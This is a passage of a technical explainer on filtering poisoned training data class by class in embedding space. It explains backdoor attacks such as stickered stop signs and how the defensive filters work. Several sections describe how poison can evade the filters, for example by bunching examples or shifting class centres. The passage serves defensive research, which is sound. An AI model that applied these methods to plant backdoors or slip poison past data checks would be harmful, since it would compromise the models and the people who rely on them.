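# Filtering training data class by class in embedding space to remove poison: why it works and when it fails

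## Poisoned training sets, labels and embeddings

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Most of the research studies attacks on classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Label-conditioned filtering is a defence against these attacks. The defender uses a neural network to turn each training example into an embedding, a vector of numbers, then groups the embeddings by label and searches each group for examples that do not belong there. Two groups of researchers published versions of the idea in 2018, and researchers have since been studying when it works and when it misses poison.

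### Who plants poison, and what for

Most organisations get at least some of their training data from others. They scrape it, buy it or pay crowdworkers to label it, and each route can give an attacker a chance to poison the data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, name malicious curators, malicious crowdworkers and compromised data sources as threats. Fine-tuning services, which let customers upload examples to adapt an existing model, are a newer route for attackers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat them as a separate threat.

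Whether filtering can help depends on how much the attacker controls. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes full control, where the attacker trains the model and hands it over, from partial control. Under full control, the customer never sees the training data and so has nothing to filter. Filtering suits the case where the attacker only contributes data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of this case, in which the attacker changes some of the contributed images, and their labels if the attack requires it, but does not take part in training. The defender has the whole data set and trains the model, but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, what the poison looks like or which class it targets. The defender also has a few trusted examples, 30 per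 class by default. Other researchers assume the defender has none.

An attacker may want to lower the model's accuracy overall by adding enough bad examples, though the owner can notice this with an ordinary test set. A subtler attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as a single photograph, without changing how it handles anything else. Most of the filtering literature deals with a third aim, the backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present.

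*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard example, and used a data set of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The researchers added a sticker the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network then classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor, so a test set without stickers would have given the owner little reason to suspect a problem.

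In this example, stop signs are the source class, the class the poisoned images really belong to. Speed limits are the target class, the class they are labeled as. So if a defender sorts the training set by label, the poisoned images will be grouped with the speed limits.

The stickered stop sign is dirty-label poison because anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poison has a label that looks right. A speed-limit sign with a faint alteration, labelled as a speed limit, would pass a human check, and the attacker doesn't need to control the labelling. Other attacks change only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 3% of the training labels flipped and no images changed, the trained network classified 99.7% of trucks with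 the trigger as deer.

### Embeddings and where they come from

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The final layer outputs a score for every class, and the embedding is usually the output of a layer shortly before it. In the small image network that Dey and Islam used, the embedding has 64 numbers. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings, so distances between embeddings carry information that distances between raw images mostly lack. Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the embeddings separated poison from clean data with nearly 100% accuracy, while the same procedure on raw pixels was 58.6% accurate.

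Researchers choose the layer partly by trial and error. Chen and colleagues detected poison better using the last hidden layer alone than when they added earlier ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) found that many of the later layers worked, and chose one slightly further back because using it removed the most poison on average.

A defender can get embeddings by training a network on the suspect data, poison included. The network will learn the backdoor, which makes the poison visible in the embeddings. Chen and colleagues reason that the network assigns an ordinary speed-limit sign to its class because of speed-limit features, and a stickered stop sign to the same class because of stop-sign features together with the sticker. The two kinds of image should therefore have different embeddings. However, the network has also been fitting the labels that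 the defender wants to check, and this can pull the poison's embeddings towards those of its false class.

The alternative is to take embeddings from a separate encoder that was not trained on these labels. Dey and Islam measured the difference this makes by keeping the poison and the test fixed and changing only the embeddings. Their poison consisted mainly of dogs labelled as cats, and their test counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label. They report AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.546 with embeddings from the poisoned network and 0.967 with embeddings from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. It was 0.995 with embeddings from a network that had the same design as the poisoned one but was trained on the correct labels. A defender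 could not train that last network without already having the correct labels, but its result shows that the poisoned network did badly because it had fitted the poisoned labels, not because networks trained on labels do badly in general.

A separate encoder can make a filter worse if the filter only looks for a second cluster inside a class and does not compare examples with their labels. On the same dogs and cats, one such filter scored 0.903 within the target class using the poisoned network's embeddings, but 0.122, well below chance, using DINOv2's. According to Dey and Islam, training on the poison creates the second cluster, so an encoder that never learned the backdoor does not have one.

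An intermediate option is to train the encoder on the suspect recordings without their labels, as Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*.

### The common pipeline

Most label-conditioned filters share the same steps:

1. Run every training example through a network and keep its embedding.
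2. Sort the embeddings by label, which makes a small amount of poison a much larger share of the group it sits in.
3. Within each group, score every example for how far it departs from the rest, or split the group into clusters and judge each cluster.
4. Remove the examples with the worst scores, or the suspicious cluster.
5. Train a new model on what is left.

In the traffic-sign case, the stickered stop signs should stand out from the real speed-limit signs at the third step. But the defender does not know that speed limits are the target, so they have to filter the stop-sign and warning-sign classes in the same way, and every image removed from those classes is a clean one.

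Dey and Islam describe a filter as three choices: the embedding, the score and the rule that turns scores into deletions. The rule is easy to overlook. They tried a filter whose scores are calibrated separately within each class, and first had it delete the 2,728 worst-scoring images in the whole data set. Of these, 2,372 came from outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned images, and the filter caught 23% of the poison. Deleting the same number of images from that class alone would have caught 80%.

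The last step can take less training. Chen and colleagues relabelled the poisoned examples with their source class and continued training the old network, instead of discarding those examples and starting again. On the digits, this took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data set for training from scratch.

### How much poison there is

Two different fractions describe the amount of poison, and confusing them causes trouble. Guo and colleagues define both. If a training set holds $P$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples, and $P_k$ and $N_k$ of them carry the label $k$, then

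$$\text{global poison fraction} = \frac{P}{P+N}, \qquad \text{class poison fraction} = \frac{P_k}{P_k+N_k}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images with the same label, those images make up 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of their class. Tran and colleagues found that this many could be enough to create a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of test images containing the trigger.

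When all the poison is in one class, it makes up a larger fraction of that class than of the whole training set, and the ratio between the two fractions grows with the number of classes. In the clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues tested, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, meant poisoning 10% of the target class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 0.1% of the set was 10% of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has two hundred, 0.25% of the set was half of the target class.

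Unequal class sizes can further widen the gap between the poison rate in the whole data set and the rate in a single class. Thebaud and colleagues attacked a speech-command classifier by adding a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings from a very large class of miscellaneous words and labelling them "left". These made up about 6% of the 85,511 recordings, but some 60% of those labelled "left", because the data set has only 3,577 genuine recordings of that word. Many filters rely on the assumption that most examples in every class are clean (the clean-majority assumption), which was false here.

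For some purposes, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than either fraction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents did similar damage to all the language models tested, which had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If classifiers behave the same way, adding clean data makes poison rarer, and perhaps harder to find, without making it harmless.

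### How to tell whether a filter worked

The detection rate is the share of the poison that a filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of the clean data that it removes by mistake. Even a low false positive rate can mean losing a lot of clean data. If CIFAR-10 contains 250 poisoned images, a filter with a false positive rate of 5% removes about 2,500 clean images, ten times the number of poisoned ones.

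A filter's detection rate also depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Beatrix, a filter that compares activation statistics with those of clean references, found all the poison from two of the attacks and 41% from another.

Defenders ultimately want a low attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the retrained model gives the attacker's answer. Some researchers test the trigger on inputs from every class except the target and others only on the source class, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A successful defense need not bring the rate to zero, because even a network trained on entirely correct labels confuses some classes. Dey and Islam trained such a network, and it classified 6.1% of dog images containing the trigger as cats. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%.

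An attack can still succeed after a filter removes most of the poison. In the speech experiment, one filter removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean recordings. About 1,600 poisoned recordings remained, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.75% with no defence. Thebaud and colleagues then retrained with fixed numbers of poisoned recordings left in, and found that a few dozen were enough to raise the success rate sharply. Accuracy on the whole test set barely changed, so it did not reveal the attack. The last few percent of the poison also mattered with their own filter. When the trigger was a clap, the filter removed 99.7% of the poison and the attack succeeded 0.25% of the time. When the trigger was a dog's bark, it removed 97.6%, leaving roughly 130 poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 22% of the time.

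The likely reason is that a trigger is easy to learn. It looks or sounds much the same in every poisoned example and always comes with the same label, so a network needs few examples to learn the connection. The number needed depends on the attack. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs by Tran and colleagues, the filter caught only 77% of the 250 poisoned images, leaving 57, but the backdoor's success rate after retraining was 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean model. That backdoor was already weak before filtering, with a success rate of 74%.

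The choice of examples to delete also matters. Yang and colleagues deleted as many CIFAR-10 images from each class as their filter had, but picked them at random, and the attacks still succeeded about 94% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% when the filter chose the images. A filter with a higher AUROC can still leave a more successful attack, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking of suspects, while the filter deletes only from the top. Dey and Islam compared two filters on the dogs and cats, allowing each to delete the same number of images. The one with an AUROC of 0.959 left an attack success rate of 67%, while the one with 0.951 left 26%.

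## Why sorting by label exposes poison

Sorting a training set by label changes the group that a defender compares each example with, but not the embeddings themselves. This helps in three ways. A mislabelled example that looks ordinary in the pooled data (all the classes together) can look strange among the examples that share its label. Sorting also removes the differences between classes, which account for most of the variation in the pooled data. Finally, it makes the poison a larger fraction of the group under inspection.

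### Out of place only under its label

A search that ignores labels may miss a stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit, because its embedding is close to those of hundreds of other stop signs. Among the images labelled as speed limits, its only close neighbours are the other poisoned images.

Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in handwritten digits. They merged sevens, eights and nines into one class, poisoned it with mislabelled fours, fives and sixes, and plotted the embeddings alongside clean fours, fives and sixes. The poison lay close to the clean digits from its source classes and away from the clean sevens, eights and nines. Those three digits were much less separated from one another, probably because training never required the network to tell them apart. This fits the researchers' view that the network still picks up source-class features in the poison and has to keep them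 apart from target-class features.

Poison does not always stay near its source class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, plotted poison from two source classes in a backdoored network and found that the two groups had partly merged but remained separate from the target class's clean images. The trigger seemed to matter more than the rest of the picture. In a related test on traffic signs, the poison came from a single source class and made up 0.5% of the training set. The network then gave the target label to 54.6% of trigger-carrying images drawn from all classes, and to 98.7% of random pictures that carried the trigger but belonged to no class.

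Whether poison sits among its source class or forms its own cluster, it is far from the clean examples that carry the same label, which is what a label-conditioned filter needs. The difference matters more to defences that use labels without sorting by them. Guo and colleagues describe one that finds each training example's nearest neighbours in the pooled data and removes the example if most of them carry a different label. This should work when poison sits among its source class. But if the poison forms its own tight cluster, each poisoned example's neighbours will be other poison with the same wrong label, so the defence will keep it.

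### Class differences in the pooled data

Many filters look for directions in which the embeddings vary more than they should, so it matters what else makes them vary. The covariance matrix $S$ of a set of embeddings records their variance in every direction at once: along a direction $u$ of length 1, the variance is $u^{\mathsf T} S u$. When classes are of equal size, the covariance of the pooled data splits into two parts,

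$$S_{\text{total}} = S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}},$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the class means around the overall mean and $S_{\text{within}}$ is the average spread of examples around their own class mean. A defender who sorts by label and measures each class from its own mean removes $S_{\text{between}}$ entirely.

In a well-trained classifier, $S_{\text{between}}$ is most of the total. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained networks of three designs on seven image data sets, and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly. The spread within each class shrank towards zero, and the class means moved towards equal distances from one another. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) starts from the same description of late training in its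 study of networks trained on one task after another.

When the means of $K$ classes are equally spaced, they spread out by the same amount in each of $K-1$ directions. In a ten-class network, the directions of greatest variance in the pooled embeddings will therefore mostly be the nine that separate the classes. A direction that separates a small group of poisoned examples from the clean ones will rank first only if it has more variance than all nine.

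Neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues call this pattern, could also work against the defender by pulling the poison more strongly towards its false class. They used standard data sets without planted poison, so their measurements do not show how strong this effect is. Detection depends on whether the gap between poison and clean data shrinks faster than the spread of the clean data.

### A larger share of a smaller group

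When all the poison carries one label, it makes up a larger fraction of that class than of the whole dataset, $K$ times as large if there are $K$ classes of equal size. The increase is smaller if the attacker spreads the poison over several labels, and it disappears if the poison is spread evenly over all of them.

The factor also falls as the amount of poison rises, because the poison itself enlarges the target class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, gives a formula for attacks that relabel existing images. If the attacker poisons a fraction $p$ of the data set, and the target class originally held a fraction $q$, then the class poison fraction is

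$$\frac{p}{q+p}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.1. Poisoning 1% of the images makes the target class 9% poison, about nine times the global fraction. Poisoning 10% makes it 50% poison. This is only five times the global fraction, but clean images are no longer a majority of the class.

### What poison adds to the variance of a class

The fraction of a class that is poisoned and the gap between its clean and poisoned means determine how much extra variance a filter can use. Let $e$ be the class poison fraction. The clean embeddings have mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_{\text{clean}}$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $S_{\text{poison}}$, and the gap is $D = \mu_p - \mu_c$.

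The mean of the whole class is

$$(1-e)\,\mu_c + e\,\mu_p = \mu_c + eD.$$

So the clean examples are centred at a distance $e|D|$ from the class mean, and the poison is centred on the other side of it, at a distance $(1-e)|D|$. Measuring each group's spread from the class mean, instead of from its own mean, gives

$$S_{\text{clean}} + e^2 DD^{\mathsf T} \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{poison}} + (1-e)^2 DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

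The covariance of the class is the average of these two, weighted by $1-e$ and $e$. The coefficients of $DD^{\mathsf T}$ add up to $(1-e)e^2 + e(1-e)^2 = e(1-e)$, and therefore

$$S_{\text{class}} = (1-e)\,S_{\text{clean}} + e\,S_{\text{poison}} + e(1-e)\,DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

The last term adds $e(1-e)|D|^2$ to the variance along the gap and nothing at right angles to it. This extra variance quadruples when the gap doubles and, as long as $e$ is small, roughly doubles when the amount of poison does.

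Measurements on a real network look much like this. For two of their attacks on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues compared the target class with and without its poison. The poison raised the largest singular value, which reflects the spread along the most variable direction, by 35% in one case and 85% in the other. It raised the second largest by only 8% and 16%.

### How wide the gap has to be

Extra variance does not guarantee that a filter can tell the two groups apart. Tran and colleagues give a condition under which it can. Suppose that $e$ is below one half, and that neither the clean embeddings nor the poisoned ones have a variance above $s^2$ in any direction. The condition is

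$$|D|^2 \ge \frac{6s^2}{e}.$$

Let $v$ be the direction in which the class varies most. If the condition holds, there is a cut-off distance from the class mean, measured along $v$, such that less than a fraction $e$ of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction $e$ of the poison lies within it. At $e = 0.05$, a filter using this cut-off would remove under 5% of the clean data and miss under 5% of the poison.

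The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction $s^2/t^2$ of a distribution with variance at most $s^2$ lies further than $t$ from its mean. Setting $t = s/\sqrt{e}$ makes that fraction $e$. So along any direction, all but a fraction of at most $e$ of each group lies within $s/\sqrt{e}$ of the group's mean. If the two means are at least $2s/\sqrt{e}$ apart along that direction, these parts of the two groups do not overlap.

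The best direction would be $D$ itself, but the defender doesn't know $D$ and has to use $v$. The rest of the proof shows that $v$ is a good substitute. The variance along $v$ is the largest there is, so it must be at least the $e(1-e)|D|^2$ that the poison adds along the gap. The mixture formula also says that the variance along $v$ can be at most $s^2 + e(1-e)(v\cdot D)^2$. Combining the two gives

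$$(v \cdot D)^2 \ge |D|^2 - \frac{s^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

When $|D|^2$ is at least $6s^2/e$ and $e$ is below one half, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of $|D|^2$, which is at least $4s^2/e$. The means are then at least $2s/\sqrt{e}$ apart along $v$, as required.

The condition depends only on the ratio of $|D|^2$ to $s^2$, so multiplying every embedding by ten would not affect whether it holds. When $e$ is small, the condition is also stricter than necessary for most data, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with much heavier tails.

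Filtering by distance from the class mean is less trustworthy when the poisoned fraction $e$ is large. If $D$ is the difference between the clean and poisoned means, the clean group is centred $e|D|$ from the class mean and the poisoned group $(1-e)|D|$ from it, so the two distances differ by $(1-2e)|D|$. The published proof leaves out the factor $1-2e$. With the factor restored, the argument still works at $e = 0.05$ with the constant 6, but at $e = 0.3$ it needs a constant of about 26. At $e = 0.5$ it fails however large $|D|$ is, because the two groups are equally far from the class mean.

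This probably explains a result that Tamang reports as unexplained. With half of the CIFAR-10 target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, but scoring images by their squared distance from the class mean along $v$ gave an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. (Tamang converts the scores to ranks within each class, so even a perfect filter would only have reached about 0.78.) The extra variance $e(1-e)|D|^2$ is largest at this fraction, so $v$ may well have pointed straight along the gap, but squared distance along it could not separate clean images from poisoned ones.

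### A worked example

Suppose a data set has ten classes of equal size, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The class means are at right angles to one another and 12 apart. An attacker labels some stop signs as speed limits, and their embeddings stay centred on the mean of the correctly labelled stop signs, so $|D|^2 = 144$. The poison makes up 5% of the speed-limit class and 0.5% of the whole data set. The table uses the same gap for the pooled search, an assumption that favours the pooled search.

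| | Speed-limit class | All classes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction $e$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Squared gap needed, with $s^2 = 1$ | 120 | 1,200 |
| Squared gap available | 144 | 144 |
| Variance the poison adds along the gap | 6.84 | 0.72 |
| Variance that class differences add | none | 7.2 in each of nine directions |

The speed-limit class meets the condition. Its variance is 7.84 along the gap and 1 in every other direction, so the direction of greatest variance separates the poisoned signs from the clean ones. Along that direction, the clean signs are centred 0.6 from the class mean and the poisoned signs 11.4.

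In the pooled data, the poison adds a tenth of what class differences add in each of nine directions. (The 7.2 comes from the class means: vectors at right angles and 12 apart have a squared length of 72, and dividing by ten classes gives 7.2.)

The pooled figures are still too favourable. The requirement of 1,200 accounts for the lower poison fraction but assumes that $s^2$ is 1, but the pooled clean data have a variance of 8.2 in nine directions. Using 8.2 for $s^2$ raises the requirement to 9,840. The gap is also smaller. The poison's squared distance from the overall mean is 64.8, the same as that of the real stop signs, so the poison adds only 0.32 to the variance, in a direction where the classes already differ.

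A defender could remove the class differences without splitting up the data, by subtracting from each embedding the mean for its label and then pooling the results. Tang and colleagues use a more elaborate version, which treats each embedding as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that has the same distribution in every class. They estimate that distribution from all classes together. In the worked example, simple subtraction would make the gap the most variable direction, but the poison would add only 0.68 there, a tenth of the 6.84 it adds within its own class. Most of the gain in this example comes from removing class differences, which makes the poison visible. The higher poison fraction within the class then makes the poison's contribution ten times larger.

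### Assigned labels and predicted labels

"Sorting by label" can mean using the label that came with each example or the class the trained network predicts for it. Chen and colleagues sort embeddings by label in the text of their paper, but by the network's prediction in the pseudocode.

The two agree whenever the network has learned to reproduce every training label, and most networks come close. Papyan and colleagues treated training error as effectively zero once training accuracy reached 99.9% for most of their data sets, and 99.6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They did not require 100% because inconsistent or wrong labels sometimes stop a network from memorising everything.

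Mislabeled poison could easily be among the exceptions. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% of the training set is 50 images. If all 50 were poisoned, out of 250 poisoned images in total, sorting by prediction would put a fifth of the poison back in its source class, where it looks normal. The filter would keep those images, and they might be enough for the retrained network to learn the backdoor, as a few dozen recordings were in the speech-command experiment.

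Sorting by the assigned label would keep the same 50 images in the target class, where they should be easy to find because the network still treats them as members of another class. The assigned label therefore looks like the better choice for cleaning a training set. It is also the only option when the embeddings come from a separate encoder that doesn't predict these classes.

Filters commonly sort by the training label. Tran and colleagues' procedure does this, as does a newer clustering filter in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026). The open-source version of Chen and colleagues' filter, described in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison*, takes the training labels as input and returns clusters class by class.

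Predicted labels are more useful for inputs that have no label yet, such as those a model receives after deployment. They can also help test whether a network has more than one way of reaching the same answer. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) gathered the network traffic that a backdoored model classified as benign, including attack traffic carrying the trigger, and clustered the embeddings to see whether they formed two groups.

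### Fewer examples for each estimate

The calculations so far use exact means and covariances. A defender has to estimate these from the data, and sorting by label leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

How much this matters depends on the number of examples $n$ compared with the length of the embedding $d$. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) describes a threshold that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered. If the data have variance $s^2$ in every direction and some extra variance in one, the extra variance shows up in the estimated covariance only if it exceeds

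$$s^2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

*Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) reports that the most variable direction in the sample is essentially unrelated to the true one below an equivalent threshold. Both results are for Gaussian data in the limit of large $d$ and $n$, so they are only a rough guide for real embeddings.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-10 embeddings of 4,096 numbers, with 5,000 clean examples per label. With these sizes and $s^2 = 1$, the threshold is about 0.9, and the 6.84 in the worked example is well above it. With 100 examples in the class, the threshold would be 6.4, and below about 88 examples the poison would be indistinguishable from noise. A data set with thousands of small classes could have this problem even if it were very large overall.

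Sorting still seems to help on balance in this simple model. Searching one of ten equally sized classes, rather than subtracting the class means and pooling the residuals, multiplies the poison's extra variance by ten but the threshold by only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

Tran and colleagues' formal guarantee for finite samples requires a larger gap and far more data. It raises the constant in their condition from 6 to 10, so the worked example would need a squared gap of 200, which it does not reach. It also requires on the order of $d \log n / e$ examples. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 5% poison, $d/e$ alone is about 82,000, roughly sixteen times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. A filter may well succeed with less, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

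Hayase and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data alone from a class that still contains poison, which takes even more examples. The method they use has guarantees when the number of examples is on the order of $d^2/e^2$, and $d^2$ alone is nearly 17 million here. They therefore compress the embeddings to far fewer dimensions first, which risks discarding the direction that separates the poison.

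Hayase and colleagues wanted the clean covariance because, in real data, they often found the poison separated along a direction of low variance, while the class varied much more in others. The worked example assumes instead that clean embeddings vary equally in all directions. Sorting by label doesn't remove this uneven variation. If the speed-limit signs had a variance of 10 in some unrelated direction, perhaps because of lighting, that direction would rank above the one along the gap, where the variance is 7.84. With $s^2 = 10$, the squared gap needed within the class would be 1,200, as high as the table's figure for the pooled data.

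Filters may leave very small classes unchecked. The filter in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* does not split classes with fewer than ten examples, so it keeps everything in them, including any poison.

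## Distance limits and two-way clustering within each class

The simplest way to search a class for poison is to find the centre of its embeddings and remove the examples furthest from it. This works if poison lies further out than almost all the clean examples. Activation clustering instead splits each class into two groups and checks whether either group is poison. It can find poison that is not especially far from the centre, as long as the poisoned examples lie together and there are enough of them.

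### The sphere rule and the slab rule

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define two distance limits for data with two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the mean of the examples labelled $y$, and $\mu_{y'}$ the mean of the other class. The sphere rule keeps an example $x$ with label $y$ only if

$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y,$$

and the slab rule keeps it only if

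$$|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y-\mu_{y'})| \le b_y.$$

The slab rule measures how far an example lies from its class centre only along the line joining the two class centres. The defender chooses the limits $r_y$ and $b_y$ to remove a fixed share of each class, such as 5%.

The sphere rule gets weaker as embeddings get longer. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction and that the mislabelled stop signs are centred 12 away from the real speed-limit signs. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, the squared distance of a clean sign from the clean centre averages $d$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}$. The stop signs average 144 more. When $d$ is 64, the standard deviation is about 11, so the stop signs are easy to spot. When $d$ is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 91, and a limit that removes 5% of the clean signs misses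 about half of the stop signs.

Along the line joining the two centres, the stop signs are 12 standard deviations away however long the embeddings are. The slab rule would catch them easily, but it does not limit how far poison can lie to the side of that line, so defenders can apply both rules. This is harder with more than two classes, because a class in a ten-class data set has nine such lines and the defender does not know which one leads to the source class.

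### How far poison can move the centre

A defender without trusted data has to compute the centres from the suspect data. If a fraction $e$ of a class is poison, all of it at distance $R$ from the clean centre in the same direction, the poison moves the centre by $eR$. The poison is then only $(1-e)R$ from the shifted centre, so a sphere of radius $r$ around that centre lets in poison up to $r/(1-e)$ from the clean centre. This limit is $1.03r$ if 3% of the class is poison and $1.3r$ if 23% is. A single example could move the centre any distance if it were far enough away, but the filter would then remove it.

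The slab rule is easier to disturb because poison can turn the line between the centres. If the clean centres are a distance $G$ apart and poison at distance $R$ moves one of them sideways by $eR$, the line turns through an angle whose tangent is $eR/G$. When $R = 3G$, the angle is about 5 degrees if $e$ is 3% and 35 degrees if it is 23%. Distances that large are realistic in high-dimensional embeddings, because the sphere has to be wide enough to hold clean examples that vary a little in thousands of directions.

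In experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, large amounts of poison subverted the limits. The researchers trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using raw pixels and dogs from fish using embeddings from a public image network. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error rate and could add 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, making 23% of the combined set poison.

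When both rules used the true class centres, no attack the researchers tried pushed the error above 4% on either task. The approximate upper bound on the error from any attack was 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish, assuming that test error stays close to training error and that removing some clean outliers does little harm. When the rules used centres computed from the poisoned data, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish, because the poison had turned the slab so far that examples well outside the original limits could pass. With 5% poison or less, the researchers could still certify both tasks as safe.

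Trusted examples would solve this problem. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender has an initial clean data set that the attacker cannot change, and computes the centres from it.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

Both limits can fail even when they use the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues also tested such limits on a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from the words they contain, and adding 3% poison raised its error from 12% to 23%. The researchers attribute this to the data's 89,527 dimensions, one for each distinct word. Most of the words are irrelevant to the classification, so they enlarge the region where poison can lie but don't move the two classes further apart.

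In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked defenders who compute their centres from the suspect data. They added 3% poison, and each filter removed the most extreme 5% of every class, so the filters removed more examples than the attacker had added. The table shows the error rates of a linear classifier. Each figure for poisoned data comes from whichever of the five filters protected the classifier best.

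| Data set | Clean training examples | Numbers per example | Error, clean data | Error, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

For the Enron emails, 3% is only about 124 messages. On the full set of ten handwritten digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

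These attacks did not need to move the centres. Consistent with the formula $eR$, 3% poison hardly shifts them. The researchers could therefore calculate the limits from clean data, search inside them for the most harmful examples, and expect most of the poison to pass when the defender recalculated. Allowing for the small shift gained the attacker only a few extra percentage points on the Enron emails. The shift mattered more when there was a lot of poison. With 30% poison on the ones and sevens, the attack added 1.1 percentage points to the error if it ignored the shift and 7.5 if it exploited it.

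The other three filters looked for examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, that a trained model fitted badly, or that lay outside the main directions of variation in the data. Poison that is bunched together can pass all three, most obviously the neighbour test, because each poisoned example has other poison close by. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class linear classifiers of the kind they used, copies of just two distinct poisoned examples can produce any model that a more varied set can, as long as the filters' limits are fixed and the region they allow is convex. Under those conditions, an attacker can bunch the poison without weakening the attack.

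The limits did reduce the damage. Without the sphere rule, an attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away and change the model as much as they liked. The slab rule also helped, particularly on the image tasks. At 1% poison, the error on the dogs-and-fish task was 5% with the slab rule and 8% without it.

These results are only indirect evidence about filtering embeddings for backdoors. Three of the four data sets in the table consist of pixels or word counts, not embeddings. In the fourth, the dogs and fish, the attacker could set an embedding to any values, whereas someone who uploads photographs may not be able to find one that produces the embedding they want. The attacker also knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and was trying to raise the overall error rather than plant a backdoor. However, a backdoor attacker needs less from each example, because the poison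 does not have to be extreme as long as the network learns the trigger.

A distance limit also applies to each example separately. If a hundred stickered stop signs lie close together just inside the limit, the sphere rule keeps them all, even if no real speed-limit signs are nearby.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues search for such groups directly. Activation clustering takes embeddings from the last hidden layer of a network trained on the suspect data, sorts them by label, and then treats each class in three steps:

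1. Reduce every embedding to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
2. Split the class into two clusters with 2-means.
3. Test whether either cluster is poison.

The sphere rule was weakened because small variations in thousands of directions can hide a large difference in one. Reducing the number of dimensions in the embeddings addresses this problem. Results were about equally good with 6, 10 and 14 components. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, worked less well.

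The 2-means algorithm starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It aims to minimize the total squared distance between the examples and their assigned centres.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poison:

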